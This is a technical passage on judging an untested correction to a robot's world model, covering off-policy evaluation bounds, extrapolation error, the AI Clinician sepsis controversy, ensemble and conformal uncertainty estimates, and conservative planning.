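Ten matching runs can all succeed by luck. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) sets out the stricter aim of high-confidence evaluation, which is a lower bound on the policy's value that is correct with a chosen probability. Thomas and colleagues proposed several such bounds in 2015. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses one of them, which follows from the empirical Bernstein inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities. Take n runs whose weighted rewards lie between 0 and b, with sample mean m and sample variance V. With probability 1 − δ, the true value is at least

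m − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The first deduction grows with the spread of the weighted rewards. The second depends on the largest weighted reward that could occur, even if the records contain none that large.

In the five-step example, suppose a successful run earns 1 and a failed run earns 0, so b is 100,000. Suppose also that every matching run succeeded and the reviewer wants 95% confidence.

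| Logged runs | Matching runs, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | −0.72 |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.64 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.91 |

With a million runs, the bound is negative and therefore useless, since a success rate cannot be below zero. The bound is loose partly because it is general. A reviewer who counted ten successes in ten matching runs could conclude with the same confidence that the success rate is at least 74%. Counting is valid here only because past behaviour took the new action equally often in every situation. Otherwise, the matching runs would over-represent some situations.

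Thomas and colleagues reduced the problem by cutting off very large weights, but their bound still needs a lot of data. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) tested this bound and found that it stayed close to zero at every sample size. According to the paper, a tight bound can take ten million runs. The paper obtained a tighter bound by assuming that similar actions in similar situations have similar values. This bound reached 85% of the true value at the largest sample size. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) also obtains tighter bounds, by assuming that the true value function belongs to a family the analyst has chosen. *Bootstrapping with Models* instead resamples the records many times, using a learned model of the environment. This takes far less data, but the stated confidence is only approximate. A reviewer who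 receives a tight bound from a small dataset should ask which assumption made it possible.

### No records of the new wheels

The robot has never crossed the aisle fast with its new wheels. The old policy took this action with probability zero, so the action has no valid importance ratio. Every logged run has a weight of zero under the new plan, so the effective sample size is zero and weighted importance sampling divides zero by zero. A program that uses the ordinary average may print 0, which looks like a bad result but only reflects the absence of data.

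Fast crossings from before the wheel change wouldn't supply the missing evidence, however many there were, because they were made on the old wheels. Off-policy evaluation corrects for a change of policy in an unchanged environment, but the note reports a change in the environment itself. The reviewer should therefore discard all records from before the change the correction describes, unless there is good reason to think the change doesn't affect them. Logs from another robot that already has the new wheels would be relevant, provided its floor, load and speed were similar.

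Some corrections are easier to check. If a note tells the robot that a different route to the loading dock is quicker, and the robot has occasionally taken that route for other reasons, the existing logs may show whether the note is right.

### Values for actions that nobody tried

A learned value function can hide such a gap. The function, usually a neural network, estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given situation, and it returns a number for every action, whether or not the action appears in the data. Suppose developers fit one to the robot's slow crossings, at speeds between 0.6 and 1.0 m/s. In those records, a higher speed always saved time and never caused a collision. The network may well continue this trend and assign its highest value to crossing at 2 m/s, even though the data include no crossings at that speed.

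Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The network learns to match the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next action. The data supply the reward and the next situation, but the policy being trained chooses the next action. If that action is absent from the data, its value is a guess, which training passes back to earlier steps as if it were an observation.

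They demonstrated the effect with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One agent learned by acting for a million steps. A second agent trained alongside it with the same algorithm and the same records, but never acted. The second agent did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, it learned from the records of a trained expert. It soon abandoned the expert's actions because it overrated others, and it failed to learn the task. Its value estimates were unstable even when it learned from a large dataset with deliberately varied actions.

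An agent that can try an overrated action will get a poor result and lower its estimate. Without new trials, the error stays and the policy keeps choosing overrated actions, just as a planner favours plans that its world model overrates. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore restricted the agent to actions similar to those in the data. They proved that, in finite environments without chance, such an agent does at least as well as the recorded behaviour from any recorded starting point. Later methods such as CQL, MOPO and MOReL add caution in other ways. For the wheel note, a strict restriction would keep the robot slow, which is safe but leaves the note unchecked.

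Good labels alone don't solve the problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, considers a policy trained on the correct action for every recorded situation, with an error rate of ε in similar situations. Over a run of H steps, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because a first mistake can take the agent into situations that the records do not contain, where the error rate ε no longer applies. If the developers could also collect correct actions for the situations that the policy itself reaches, the bound would grow with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, H²ε is 100 mistakes and Hε is one.

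### A treatment policy for sepsis

The best-known attempt to justify a new policy from old records is a 2018 paper on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors disagree about how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) each patient with sepsis should get. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presented a policy for choosing both doses.

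They trained it on 17,083 admissions to the intensive care units of one American teaching hospital, using up to 72 hours of data per patient in four-hour steps. They grouped 48 measurements into 750 patient states and divided each drug's doses into five levels, giving 25 possible actions. They rewarded the model when a patient survived and penalized it when a patient died. They built 500 versions and used weighted importance sampling on held-out patients to choose the one whose policy had the highest 95% lower bound on estimated value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

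On a scale from −100 to +100, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the university's announcement by Wighton, presented this as a possible gain in survival. The size of the improvement was a reason for caution because, as the announcement also noted, attempts to develop new treatments for sepsis over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed.

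Testing on separate hospitals protects against picking the best of 500 versions by luck, but not against poor coverage, because the doctors there did not follow the new policy either. They gave close to the policy's recommended dose of vasopressor about 58% of the time and of fluid about 36% of the time, so both doses matched at no more than about 36% of steps. The average record in the training data had 14.4 steps. If each step matched independently at that 36% rate, only about one record of that length in 2.5 million would match from beginning to end.

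In practice, agreement depends partly on how sick the patient is. A stable patient who needs neither drug can receive treatment that matches the policy at every step, and such patients are also more likely to survive. Jeter and colleagues (2019) make this their core criticism in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that the same evaluation method usually rated a policy of giving no drugs at all above the doctors' treatment.

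Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the method evaluates the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, and that these patients are the healthiest. They argued that this bias did not explain their own result, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. This is a fair objection to the attempted replication, but the no-drug result still shows that the method can give a high value to a policy that would plainly endanger patients. The AI Clinician differs from the no-drug policy, which makes this particular bias less likely but does not show that its own estimate is accurate.

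*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports another criticism from 2019, which describes extrapolation error in medicine. The usual treatments for the sickest patients have consistently poor outcomes because those patients often die. A rare treatment may have a high estimated value based on a few survivors, and the policy will then recommend it. The developers had tried to prevent this by excluding rarely used actions. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had taken the recommended action, but in the other 237, 5% or fewer had. Even with 5% agreement at each step, very little of the data would match the policy over several steps.

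*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* tests four more advanced forms of importance sampling on sepsis data and concludes that all of them are unreliable for this purpose. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accepted that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that their confidence interval might be biased. They stressed that they had tested the system only on past data and that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

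Since then, the system has moved slowly towards clinical use. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, assessed it against four defined clinical hazards. In the XP1 study, the developers ran it in "shadow mode" in two British hospital groups. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* specifies that the doctors on duty would not receive its recommendations. Such a study can compare the recommendations with doctors' decisions for current patients, but it cannot show what would have happened if a patient had received a different dose.

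The follow-up study, XP2, is meant to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. In early 2026, *AI Clinician XP2*, the registry copy on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, listed 64 planned participants and the status "not yet enrolling". XP2 is a feasibility study to prepare for a randomized trial, so the comparison that could confirm the benefit claimed in 2018 had not yet been made.

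*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors instead of the policy. In the experiment, 38 intensive care physicians received invented AI advice while treating a mannequin. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. Human review can therefore catch many extreme errors, but the experiment provides no evidence about the AI Clinician's own doses.

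In a more recent viewpoint, *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) warn that earlier treatment decisions shaped the outcomes in old records. If doctors limit treatment because they expect a patient to die, the records will link limited treatment with death, whether or not fuller treatment would have helped. Adding data from more hospitals with the same habits would not remove that bias.

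### Trials hidden in offline results

Many published offline results depend on real trials to choose settings that must be fixed before training, such as how strongly to penalize unfamiliar actions. Developers commonly train many policies offline with different settings, try each in the target environment and report the best.

For the robot, this would defeat the purpose. Trying 20 versions in 50 fast crossings each takes 1,000 real crossings. If the wheel note is wrong, those crossings would be expected to cause 20 collisions before the policy goes into use.

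In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found that much of the literature relies on such tuning without reporting how many trials it took. They separate true zero-shot learning, in which developers train one policy and release it unchanged, from methods that choose among several policies before or after release and methods that continue to train after release. They also noticed a less obvious leak, in which earlier methods that learn a world model took the rule for when a run ends, such as when a robot has fallen over, directly from the test environment. In the warehouse, this would be like programming the correct conditions for a collision into the model and then crediting it with predicting collisions.

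To show how many trial runs it takes to find a good policy, the researchers trained 20 policies per method and repeatedly drew eight of them. A selection procedure tried these policies one run at a time, and after each run the researchers recorded how good the policy it currently rated best was. No method was consistently best across the nine datasets. The developers of the three methods based on world models had originally tested them on simulated walking and running. On other tasks, these methods ranked no higher than sixth of ten and failed to beat plain imitation of the recorded behaviour.

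A few extra trials sometimes made the choice worse. Some policies scored poorly on average but occasionally scored very high, and the procedure became more likely to pick one of these as it tried more policies for the first time. Someone who tests each version of a corrected robot once and releases the one that crosses fastest could make the same mistake.

Later work either limits the number of real trials or tries to avoid them. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a fixed number of real interactions and divides them between comparing policies and improving them. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, scores each policy from historical data alone and then compares the scores with actual returns. Some settings produced policies that had learned nothing useful,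 so the choice of settings can determine whether an offline method works at all. However, like any other off-policy estimate, a score from historical data cannot rank policies by what they do outside the records.

Researchers who cannot run trials sometimes report how often their policy agrees with past decisions instead. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports this among other measures, because nobody tested its policy on live patients. Low agreement is a useful warning sign. But a policy that copied the doctors' decisions exactly would score perfectly, so high agreement can't confirm that a change is an improvement.

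### Confirmed, contradicted or not covered

A reviewer should check coverage before looking at the estimated value, because a favorable estimate makes it tempting to overlook how few records support it. The result then falls into one of three categories.

| Reading | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Enough matching records from the environment as it is now, and a lower bound for the new policy above the value of current behaviour |
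| Contradicted | Enough matching records and an upper bound below the value of current behaviour, or a reliable observation that is incompatible with the correction |
| Not covered | Anything else, including a bound too wide to decide the matter |

A correction counts as "confirmed" only if the records also include the reasons for past choices and nobody used undeclared trials to select the policy. By this standard, the sepsis policy is "not covered", even though its test included nearly 80,000 admissions. That label doesn't count against a correction, but a correction gains no support just because the data don't contradict it.

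Past records can sometimes show that a correction is wrong even when they could not show that it is right. Suppose the robot made an emergency stop from 1 m/s after the wheel change and needed 0.8 m. With the same floor and load, doubling the speed at least doubles the stopping distance, so a stop from 2 m/s would take at least 1.6 m, which is over the safe limit of 1.5 m. If the robot had instead stopped in 0.3 m, that would support the supplier's figure of 1.2 m from 2 m/s but not confirm it, because the brakes have to absorb four times as much energy at the higher speed.

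The warehouse has no emergency stops on record since the technician fitted the new wheels. The past data therefore do not cover the note, and the reviewer has no reason to change the 15% chance that the supplier's figure fails in this aisle.

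## Estimating how uncertain the corrected model is

The supplier's data sheet and the warehouse's logs don't establish the robot's stopping distance from 2 m/s. A reviewer can still ask how large an error to expect in the world model's prediction. A predicted distance of 1.2 m would justify crossing fast if the expected error were 0.1 m, but not if it were 0.5 m.

Engineers commonly estimate a model's uncertainty by comparing several models, by measuring the model's past errors or, with language models, by using the probability of each word in a prediction. An untested correction can make all three estimates too small, so engineers need to check an estimate before relying on it.

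### Model uncertainty and chance

Some of the error in a prediction comes from chance in the environment, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Even with the same wheels on the same floor, stopping distances vary a little with dust and brake temperature. The rest comes from the world model's lack of data, and is called model uncertainty or epistemic uncertainty. More measurements reduce model uncertainty but not chance.

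The calculation for the aisle includes both model uncertainty and chance. The probability p that the note is wrong is model uncertainty, because measuring the true stopping distance would show whether it exceeds 1.5 m. If the note is wrong, each fast crossing has a 2% risk of collision, which is chance because it depends on what happens to be in the aisle.

Model uncertainty does not average out over many crossings the way chance does, because a wrong note is wrong at every crossing. If p is 10%, a fast crossing gains 4 seconds on average. Over 1,000 crossings, there is a 90% chance of gaining 10,000 seconds and a 10% chance of losing about 50,000, so the total will not be close to the expected gain of 4,000 seconds.

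### Disagreement between models

The usual way to estimate model uncertainty is to train an ensemble, which is a group of models for the same task:

1. Train several models on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Some engineers also give each model its own random sample of the data.
2. Have every model predict the result of the same action.
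3. Use the average as the prediction and the standard deviation between the models as the measure of model uncertainty.

Suppose an engineer trains five models on the robot's gentle stops since the wheel change, without using the technician's note. For an emergency stop from 2 m/s, the models predict stopping distances of 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.9 m. The safe limit is 1.5 m, so a planner that uses the mean of 1.34 m permits the fast crossing, while one that uses the worst case of 1.9 m forbids it.

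If each model also predicts how much stops vary by chance, the engineer can separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a standard formula, which Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, discuss:

total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means.

The five means have a variance of 0.082 m², or a standard deviation of 0.29 m. If every model predicts that stops vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the first term is 0.010 m². Model uncertainty then makes up about 89% of the total variance, and measuring a few stops could remove most of that model uncertainty.

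The disagreement among the five models shows that the gentle stops don't determine the answer, but it doesn't give a probability. One model in five predicts more than 1.5 m, and if p were therefore set to 20%, a fast crossing would lose 2 seconds on average. But the five models are not a random sample of possible truths, and the figure would have been 0% or 25% if the engineer had trained one model fewer.

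### Why agreement does not support the note

Now suppose the engineer adds the note to the training data of all five models. Four of them predict 1.2 m and one predicts 1.3 m. The standard deviation falls from 0.29 m to 0.04 m, although nobody has measured a stop. The models agree because they all learned from the same note, and they would agree just as closely if the true distance were 1.8 m.

An ensemble's standard deviation measures only how much its members differ, so it does not reflect errors they all share. Jiménez and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial curve that is hard to learn in one region, where it has almost no noise. All members of their ensemble made the same error there, so the estimate of model uncertainty stayed low and the formula counted the error as noise.

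Shared errors can be large even without a false note. *Wrong Together* (2026) examined six simulators that estimate how people in different countries respond to questions, and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six. Subtracting a bias estimated from real answers in seven countries reduced the average error in other countries from 0.194 to 0.129, but a correction estimated from unrelated questions raised it to 0.246. Disagreement among the simulators also predicted errors better for differences between two estimates than for absolute levels. A shared bias cancels out in a difference but not in an absolute level such as the safe limit of 1.5 m.

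Asking several different language models about the note is not much better if all of them can read it. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models false passages on questions they had answered correctly without help. On average, the models chose the wrong answer that the passage suggested on 75% of those questions. True passages that did not apply to the question misled them on an average of 29%, but one model followed such passages 73% of the time and the other five between 16% and 26%.

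A reviewer should therefore keep one ensemble that has never seen the note. Four of the original five models predict less than 1.5 m, and because those predictions come from braking records rather than the note, they weakly support the note. The agreement of the five corrected models adds no further evidence.

Even a well-built ensemble usually understates its errors. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a published world model of a four-legged robot with an ensemble of five members. Over 100 steps, the members' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, so it ranked predictions well, but it was much too small. If errors are normally distributed, about 68% should lie within one standard deviation of the ensemble's prediction. Only 16% did for predictions one step ahead, and 4.6% over 100 steps.

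One reason is that the five members share 89% of their parameters, so an error in the shared part affects all of them and doesn't show up as a difference between their predictions. Separately trained models did better but were still overconfident. The published program also feeds the ensemble's average back to every member after each step, which prevents the members from drifting apart as errors accumulate. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

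Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 to get the right coverage one step ahead. If the same factor applied to the five models that learned from the note, their standard deviation would rise from 0.04 m to 0.26 m. The safe limit would then be about one standard deviation above their mean of 1.22 m instead of seven. But each model needs its own factor, and Singh's rose to 31 at 100 steps, so a single constant would not have corrected even Singh's ensemble. The study covers one robot and one gait. Singh trained no policy, so the study doesn't show how much damage the overconfidence would do.

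In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested ensemble disagreement on a floor that had changed. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement stayed low throughout the area, including the slippery zone, while the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone. A safety system based on disagreement did not react enough to prevent a collision.

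*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. A simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block, and the model's uncertainty was generally higher after the researchers halved or removed the block's friction. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation that a single model predicted from recent images and motion, not as disagreement between models. The two tasks also differ, so it is unclear which difference explains the better result. In both cases the robot was already moving under the new conditions, which the reviewer wants to avoid until the note has better support.

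### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a record of actual errors to put a margin around a prediction. It works with any model:

1. Set aside n cases that the model did not see in training, and record the error of each prediction.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a confidence level of 1 − α, multiply (n + 1) by (1 − α), round up, and take the error at that position in the list.
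4. Add this error to each new prediction and subtract it to get an interval.

Suppose the logs contain 19 emergency stops on the old wheels. For 90% confidence, the method uses the 18th smallest error, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that error is 0.15 m, a prediction of 1.2 m becomes an interval from 1.05 to 1.35 m, which is entirely below the safe limit. With nine stops, the method would use the largest error, and with eight or fewer it could not give a finite 90% interval.

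The interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the next result, but only if the old errors and the new one are exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines exchangeability as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering. Someone who saw the 19 old errors and the next one in shuffled order could not tell from the values which came last.

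The wheel note breaks this assumption in two ways. First, the new wheels change how far the robot travels after braking, so errors recorded on the old wheels are not exchangeable with errors on the new ones. Ward and colleagues mention hardware wear as one reason such guarantees may fail in use, and replacing the wheels is a more abrupt change than wear. Second, the note changes what the robot does. Even with the old wheels, errors recorded at slow speeds would not be exchangeable with errors at 2 m/s.

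Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much a change in behaviour alone can affect the coverage of uncertainty intervals. They used 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm and a fixed world model whose errors were larger for larger movements. They drew calibration data mostly from the small movements and test data mostly from the large ones. As the difference between the two sets increased, intervals meant to contain the true result 90% of the time did so 82%, 69% and finally 55% of the time.

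They corrected this by weighting each calibration error by how much more often its movement occurred under the new behaviour, as in importance sampling. Coverage rose from 55% to 91%, but the effective sample size fell from 500 to 73. Capping the weights at five to keep more data reduced coverage to 84%. The correction works only if the same action in the same situation still has the same distribution of results and the calibration data contain the new actions, and the wheel note meets neither condition.

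Research in other fields has found similar results when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied models that classify satellite images. Adjusting the models' confidence using clear images barely changed the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on cloudy ones, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. An ensemble improved one model's calibration under mild and moderate disturbance but worsened it under severe disturbance. Ensembles are still a sensible default, because earlier evaluations summarized in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) found them among the most robust practical methods when conditions change.

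*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) proposes one way to relax the assumption, which is to observe a quantity that describes the change, such as traffic density, and generate artificial calibration data for its current value. For the robot, this quantity might be floor friction, but the generator would have to reproduce how friction affects braking with these wheels.

Cao and Bansal instead adjust the margin during operation. Their method widens the margin after a miss, meaning an error that exceeds it, and narrows it slightly otherwise. The underlying guarantee does not need exchangeability. For a target of 10% misses and an adjustment rate of 0.05, the actual share of misses is within 19 percentage points of the target after 100 steps and within 1.9 points after 1,000. The misses may still fall on the most dangerous steps. Because the method learns only from outcomes the agent has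 already produced, it can help after a release but cannot justify the first fast crossing.

A reviewer may be able to calibrate on earlier notes instead of earlier stops. Suppose technicians have left nine notes about stopping distances, and someone later measured each distance. The largest of the nine errors gives a 90% interval for the tenth note, if the new note is the same kind of note as the old ones. That is a strong assumption, but it is more plausible than assuming that new wheels behave like old ones.

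### A language model's token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token, meaning each word or part of a word, that it writes. One common confidence score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

q = exp((ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is about 0.62. The score measures how predictable the wording is, given everything in the model's context. A note in the context therefore affects both the prediction and the confidence in it.

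In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) gave three language models questions with accurate supporting passages that another model had rewritten to contain plausible errors, and sampled 15 answers per question. The models often gave consistently wrong answers. On questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, the false passages made their answers mostly wrong, but their uncertainty, computed from the scores behind the token probabilities, stayed low. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) also found that confidence in wrong answers rose with the share of misleading text.

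Token probabilities can still be informative when the context is sound. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a language model that predicts the outcome of running a machine-learning program. The first token of its answer indicates either the type of error or that the program will run without one. On programs outside the training data, predictions in every part of the answer tended to be more accurate when this token had a higher probability. Variations in wording do not affect this probability because a single token represents the outcome.

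*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean to decide which predictions an agent may see. In its system, WorldEvolver, the agent first drafts an action and a language model predicts the result. If the mean reaches a threshold, the agent sees the prediction and can revise the action. Otherwise, it decides without the prediction. After the agent acts, the system stores the actual result and, if the prediction was wrong, derives a written rule from the mismatch.

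The thresholds ranged from 0.999 to 0.999999, depending on the setting. At 0.99999, a 20-token prediction passes only if the model gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 99.98%. The researchers chose the thresholds from curves that compared confidence with actual accuracy, so even this filter depends on real outcomes.

The tests covered 134 tasks in ALFWorld and 90 science tasks in ScienceWorld, a similar text-based simulation. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of five attempts. ReAct and ReflAct are two ways of prompting an agent to reason before it acts.

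| Tasks, agent and language model | No world model | WorldEvolver without filter | WorldEvolver with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ReAct, Gemma 4 26B | 23.9% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
| ALFWorld, ReAct, GPT-5.4 mini | 49.3% | 43.3% | 50.7% |
| ALFWorld, ReflAct, Gemma 4 26B | 26.1% | 24.6% | 27.6% |
| ALFWorld, ReflAct, GPT-5.4 mini | 50.0% | 44.8% | 47.0% |
| ScienceWorld, ReAct, Gemma 4 26B | 44.4% | 46.7% | 52.2% |
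| ScienceWorld, ReAct, GPT-5.4 mini | 65.6% | 62.2% | 63.3% |
| ScienceWorld, ReflAct, Gemma 4 26B | 42.2% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| ScienceWorld, ReflAct, GPT-5.4 mini | 60.0% | 62.2% | 63.3% |

The filter improved the result in all eight settings, by 1 to 7 percentage points. With the filter, WorldEvolver did better than an agent without a world model in six of the eight. The largest of these gains was seven more tasks out of 90, and the confidence intervals overlap in every setting. This suggests that withholding doubtful predictions helps, especially with the weaker language model, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

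Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out that some commercial models do not provide token probabilities and that the link between confidence and accuracy can vary between environments and models. Relevant memories also sometimes led to wrong predictions. Given examples of several successful pickups, the system predicted that the agent would take a soap bottle from a bin, but nothing happened.

The filter may also miss errors caused by an untested correction. If the world model is given a correction stating that the robot stops within 1.2 m, it will probably predict a safe crossing with high confidence, and the prediction will pass the filter. WorldEvolver could learn from the mismatch between prediction and outcome afterwards, but in the warehouse that outcome might be a collision.

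### When avoiding uncertainty increases collisions

Even a good estimate of model uncertainty may be a poor measure of danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot in a 10 by 10 m arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot measured distances up to 5 m in 32 directions but could not directly observe how the obstacles moved. An episode ended when the robot reached its goal, when it hit something, or after 200 steps.

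At each step the planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions and chose the one with the lowest cost. The cost consisted mainly of the predicted distance to the goal plus a weighted risk term. Wang kept the world model and the planner the same and tried four versions of the risk term:

- Disagreement measured how much the world model's predictions varied along the planned path.
- The obstacle distance was the shortest distance to any obstacle along the path, based on the obstacles' currently observed positions.
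- The time to collision was the number of steps until the robot would come within 0.4 m of an obstacle.
- The collision predictor was a small neural network that had learned from about 50,000 past steps whether a step ended in a collision.

Each condition had 200 episodes, with the same starting positions, goals and obstacles in all of them. The table shows the share that ended in a collision.

| Weight of the risk term | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Obstacle distance |
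|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalizing uncertainty raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%, while the other signals lowered it to between 1% and 14%. The increase, from 52 collisions to 68, could be partly due to chance, and Wang reports no separate significance test for it. The difference between disagreement and the collision predictor at the highest weight is much clearer (p < 0.0001). The results therefore give better support for concluding that the uncertainty penalty failed to protect the robot than for concluding that such penalties generally cause collisions.

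The explanation is that the model was most uncertain in open areas with little data, where there was nothing to hit. Once the robot had observed a moving obstacle, the model could predict the next state fairly well, so disagreement was low where a collision was likely. Over about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. A planner that avoided uncertainty therefore chose narrow passages, where the dangers were predictable, over open space.

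A more accurate world model did not solve the problem either. Wang compared four types of model. Three led to equivalent results, although their prediction errors differed by a factor of two. The fourth, an ensemble, predicted more accurately than two of those three but had the highest collision rate, at 38%.

These results come from one small, partly observed environment with a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe positions. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better where the agent can observe everything and small changes in action have small effects. It is also unsurprising that the obstacle distance worked well, because a collision in this simulation means being too close to an obstacle. Few real tasks have a measurement so closely tied to failure.

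The warehouse could have the same problem. The corrected model may assign very low uncertainty to the aisle, because the note covers it, and high uncertainty to a rarely used storage area where nothing is in the way. A penalty on uncertainty would then send the robot through the aisle at speed instead of through the storage area.

### Testing the uncertainty signal

Before using an uncertainty signal, a reviewer should measure how well it predicts real failures. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every failure scores higher than every success.

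In Wang's experiment, disagreement had an AUC of 0.60, the collision predictor 0.97 and the obstacle distance 1.00, which matches their order in preventing collisions. Wang recommends four steps:

1. Compute the AUC, or the correlation with the outcome, on labelled cases that nobody used to build the signal.
2. Reject the signal if the AUC is below 0.65 or the correlation is weaker than 0.3.
3. If it passes, use the smallest penalty that meets the safety target.
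4. Keep measuring the AUC during operation, and switch to a more direct measurement if it falls.

The cut-offs are Wang's own choices, and other applications may need stricter ones. The check also needs real outcomes that include failures. Suppose a reviewer has 20 measured stops, four of which exceeded 1.5 m. That gives 4 × 16 = 64 pairs of a dangerous and a safe stop. If the dangerous stop had the higher uncertainty score in 48 of them, the AUC is 48/64 = 0.75. With so few failures, the margin of error is about ±0.3, so the score might be no better than guessing.

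If the decision depends on a probability, the stated risks must be accurate, which a high AUC does not guarantee. A signal can rank cases perfectly and still give every risk as a tenth of its true size. Fast crossing is worthwhile only if p is below one in six, so the reviewer needs to know whether about 10% of the cases with a stated risk of 10% fail.

The same applies when an agent states its own confidence in words. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that such scores can rank tasks but must be recalibrated before they are used as probabilities.

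In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training on real outcomes reduced the average gap between the agent's confidence and its success from 0.42 to below 0.12 on ALFWorld. The agent mainly learned to recognize which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

The reviewer cannot validate any of these signals for the note without measured emergency stops on the new wheels. Measuring enough stops to do so would also test the note directly. Until those stops are measured, the planner should receive the 1.1 to 1.9 m range from the models that were not given the note, and that range should be marked as unvalidated. The reviewer's estimate of p stays at 19.2%, however closely the corrected models agree.

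## Planning conservatively with a corrected model

The planner still needs a rule for choosing an action, given the range of stopping distances and the 19.2% chance that the note is wrong. Conservative planning, also called pessimism, gives low ratings to poorly understood actions. Researchers developed four well-known methods between 2017 and 2020 for offline reinforcement learning, where the records and the later test come from the same environment. A planner that works from an untested correction uses these methods outside that setting.

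### A penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward that the world model predicts:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here r is the predicted reward for taking action a in situation s, u is an estimate of the world model's error there, and λ sets how heavily that error counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still gives this as the generic formula. The method has four steps:

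1. Train several neural networks on the records. Each predicts the next situation and the reward, with a standard deviation.
2. Start from a recorded situation and let the current policy act in these models for a few steps (one or five in most of the experiments).
3. At each step, subtract λ times the largest predicted standard deviation from the predicted reward.
4. Improve the policy on these simulated runs, mixed with a small share of real records, and repeat.

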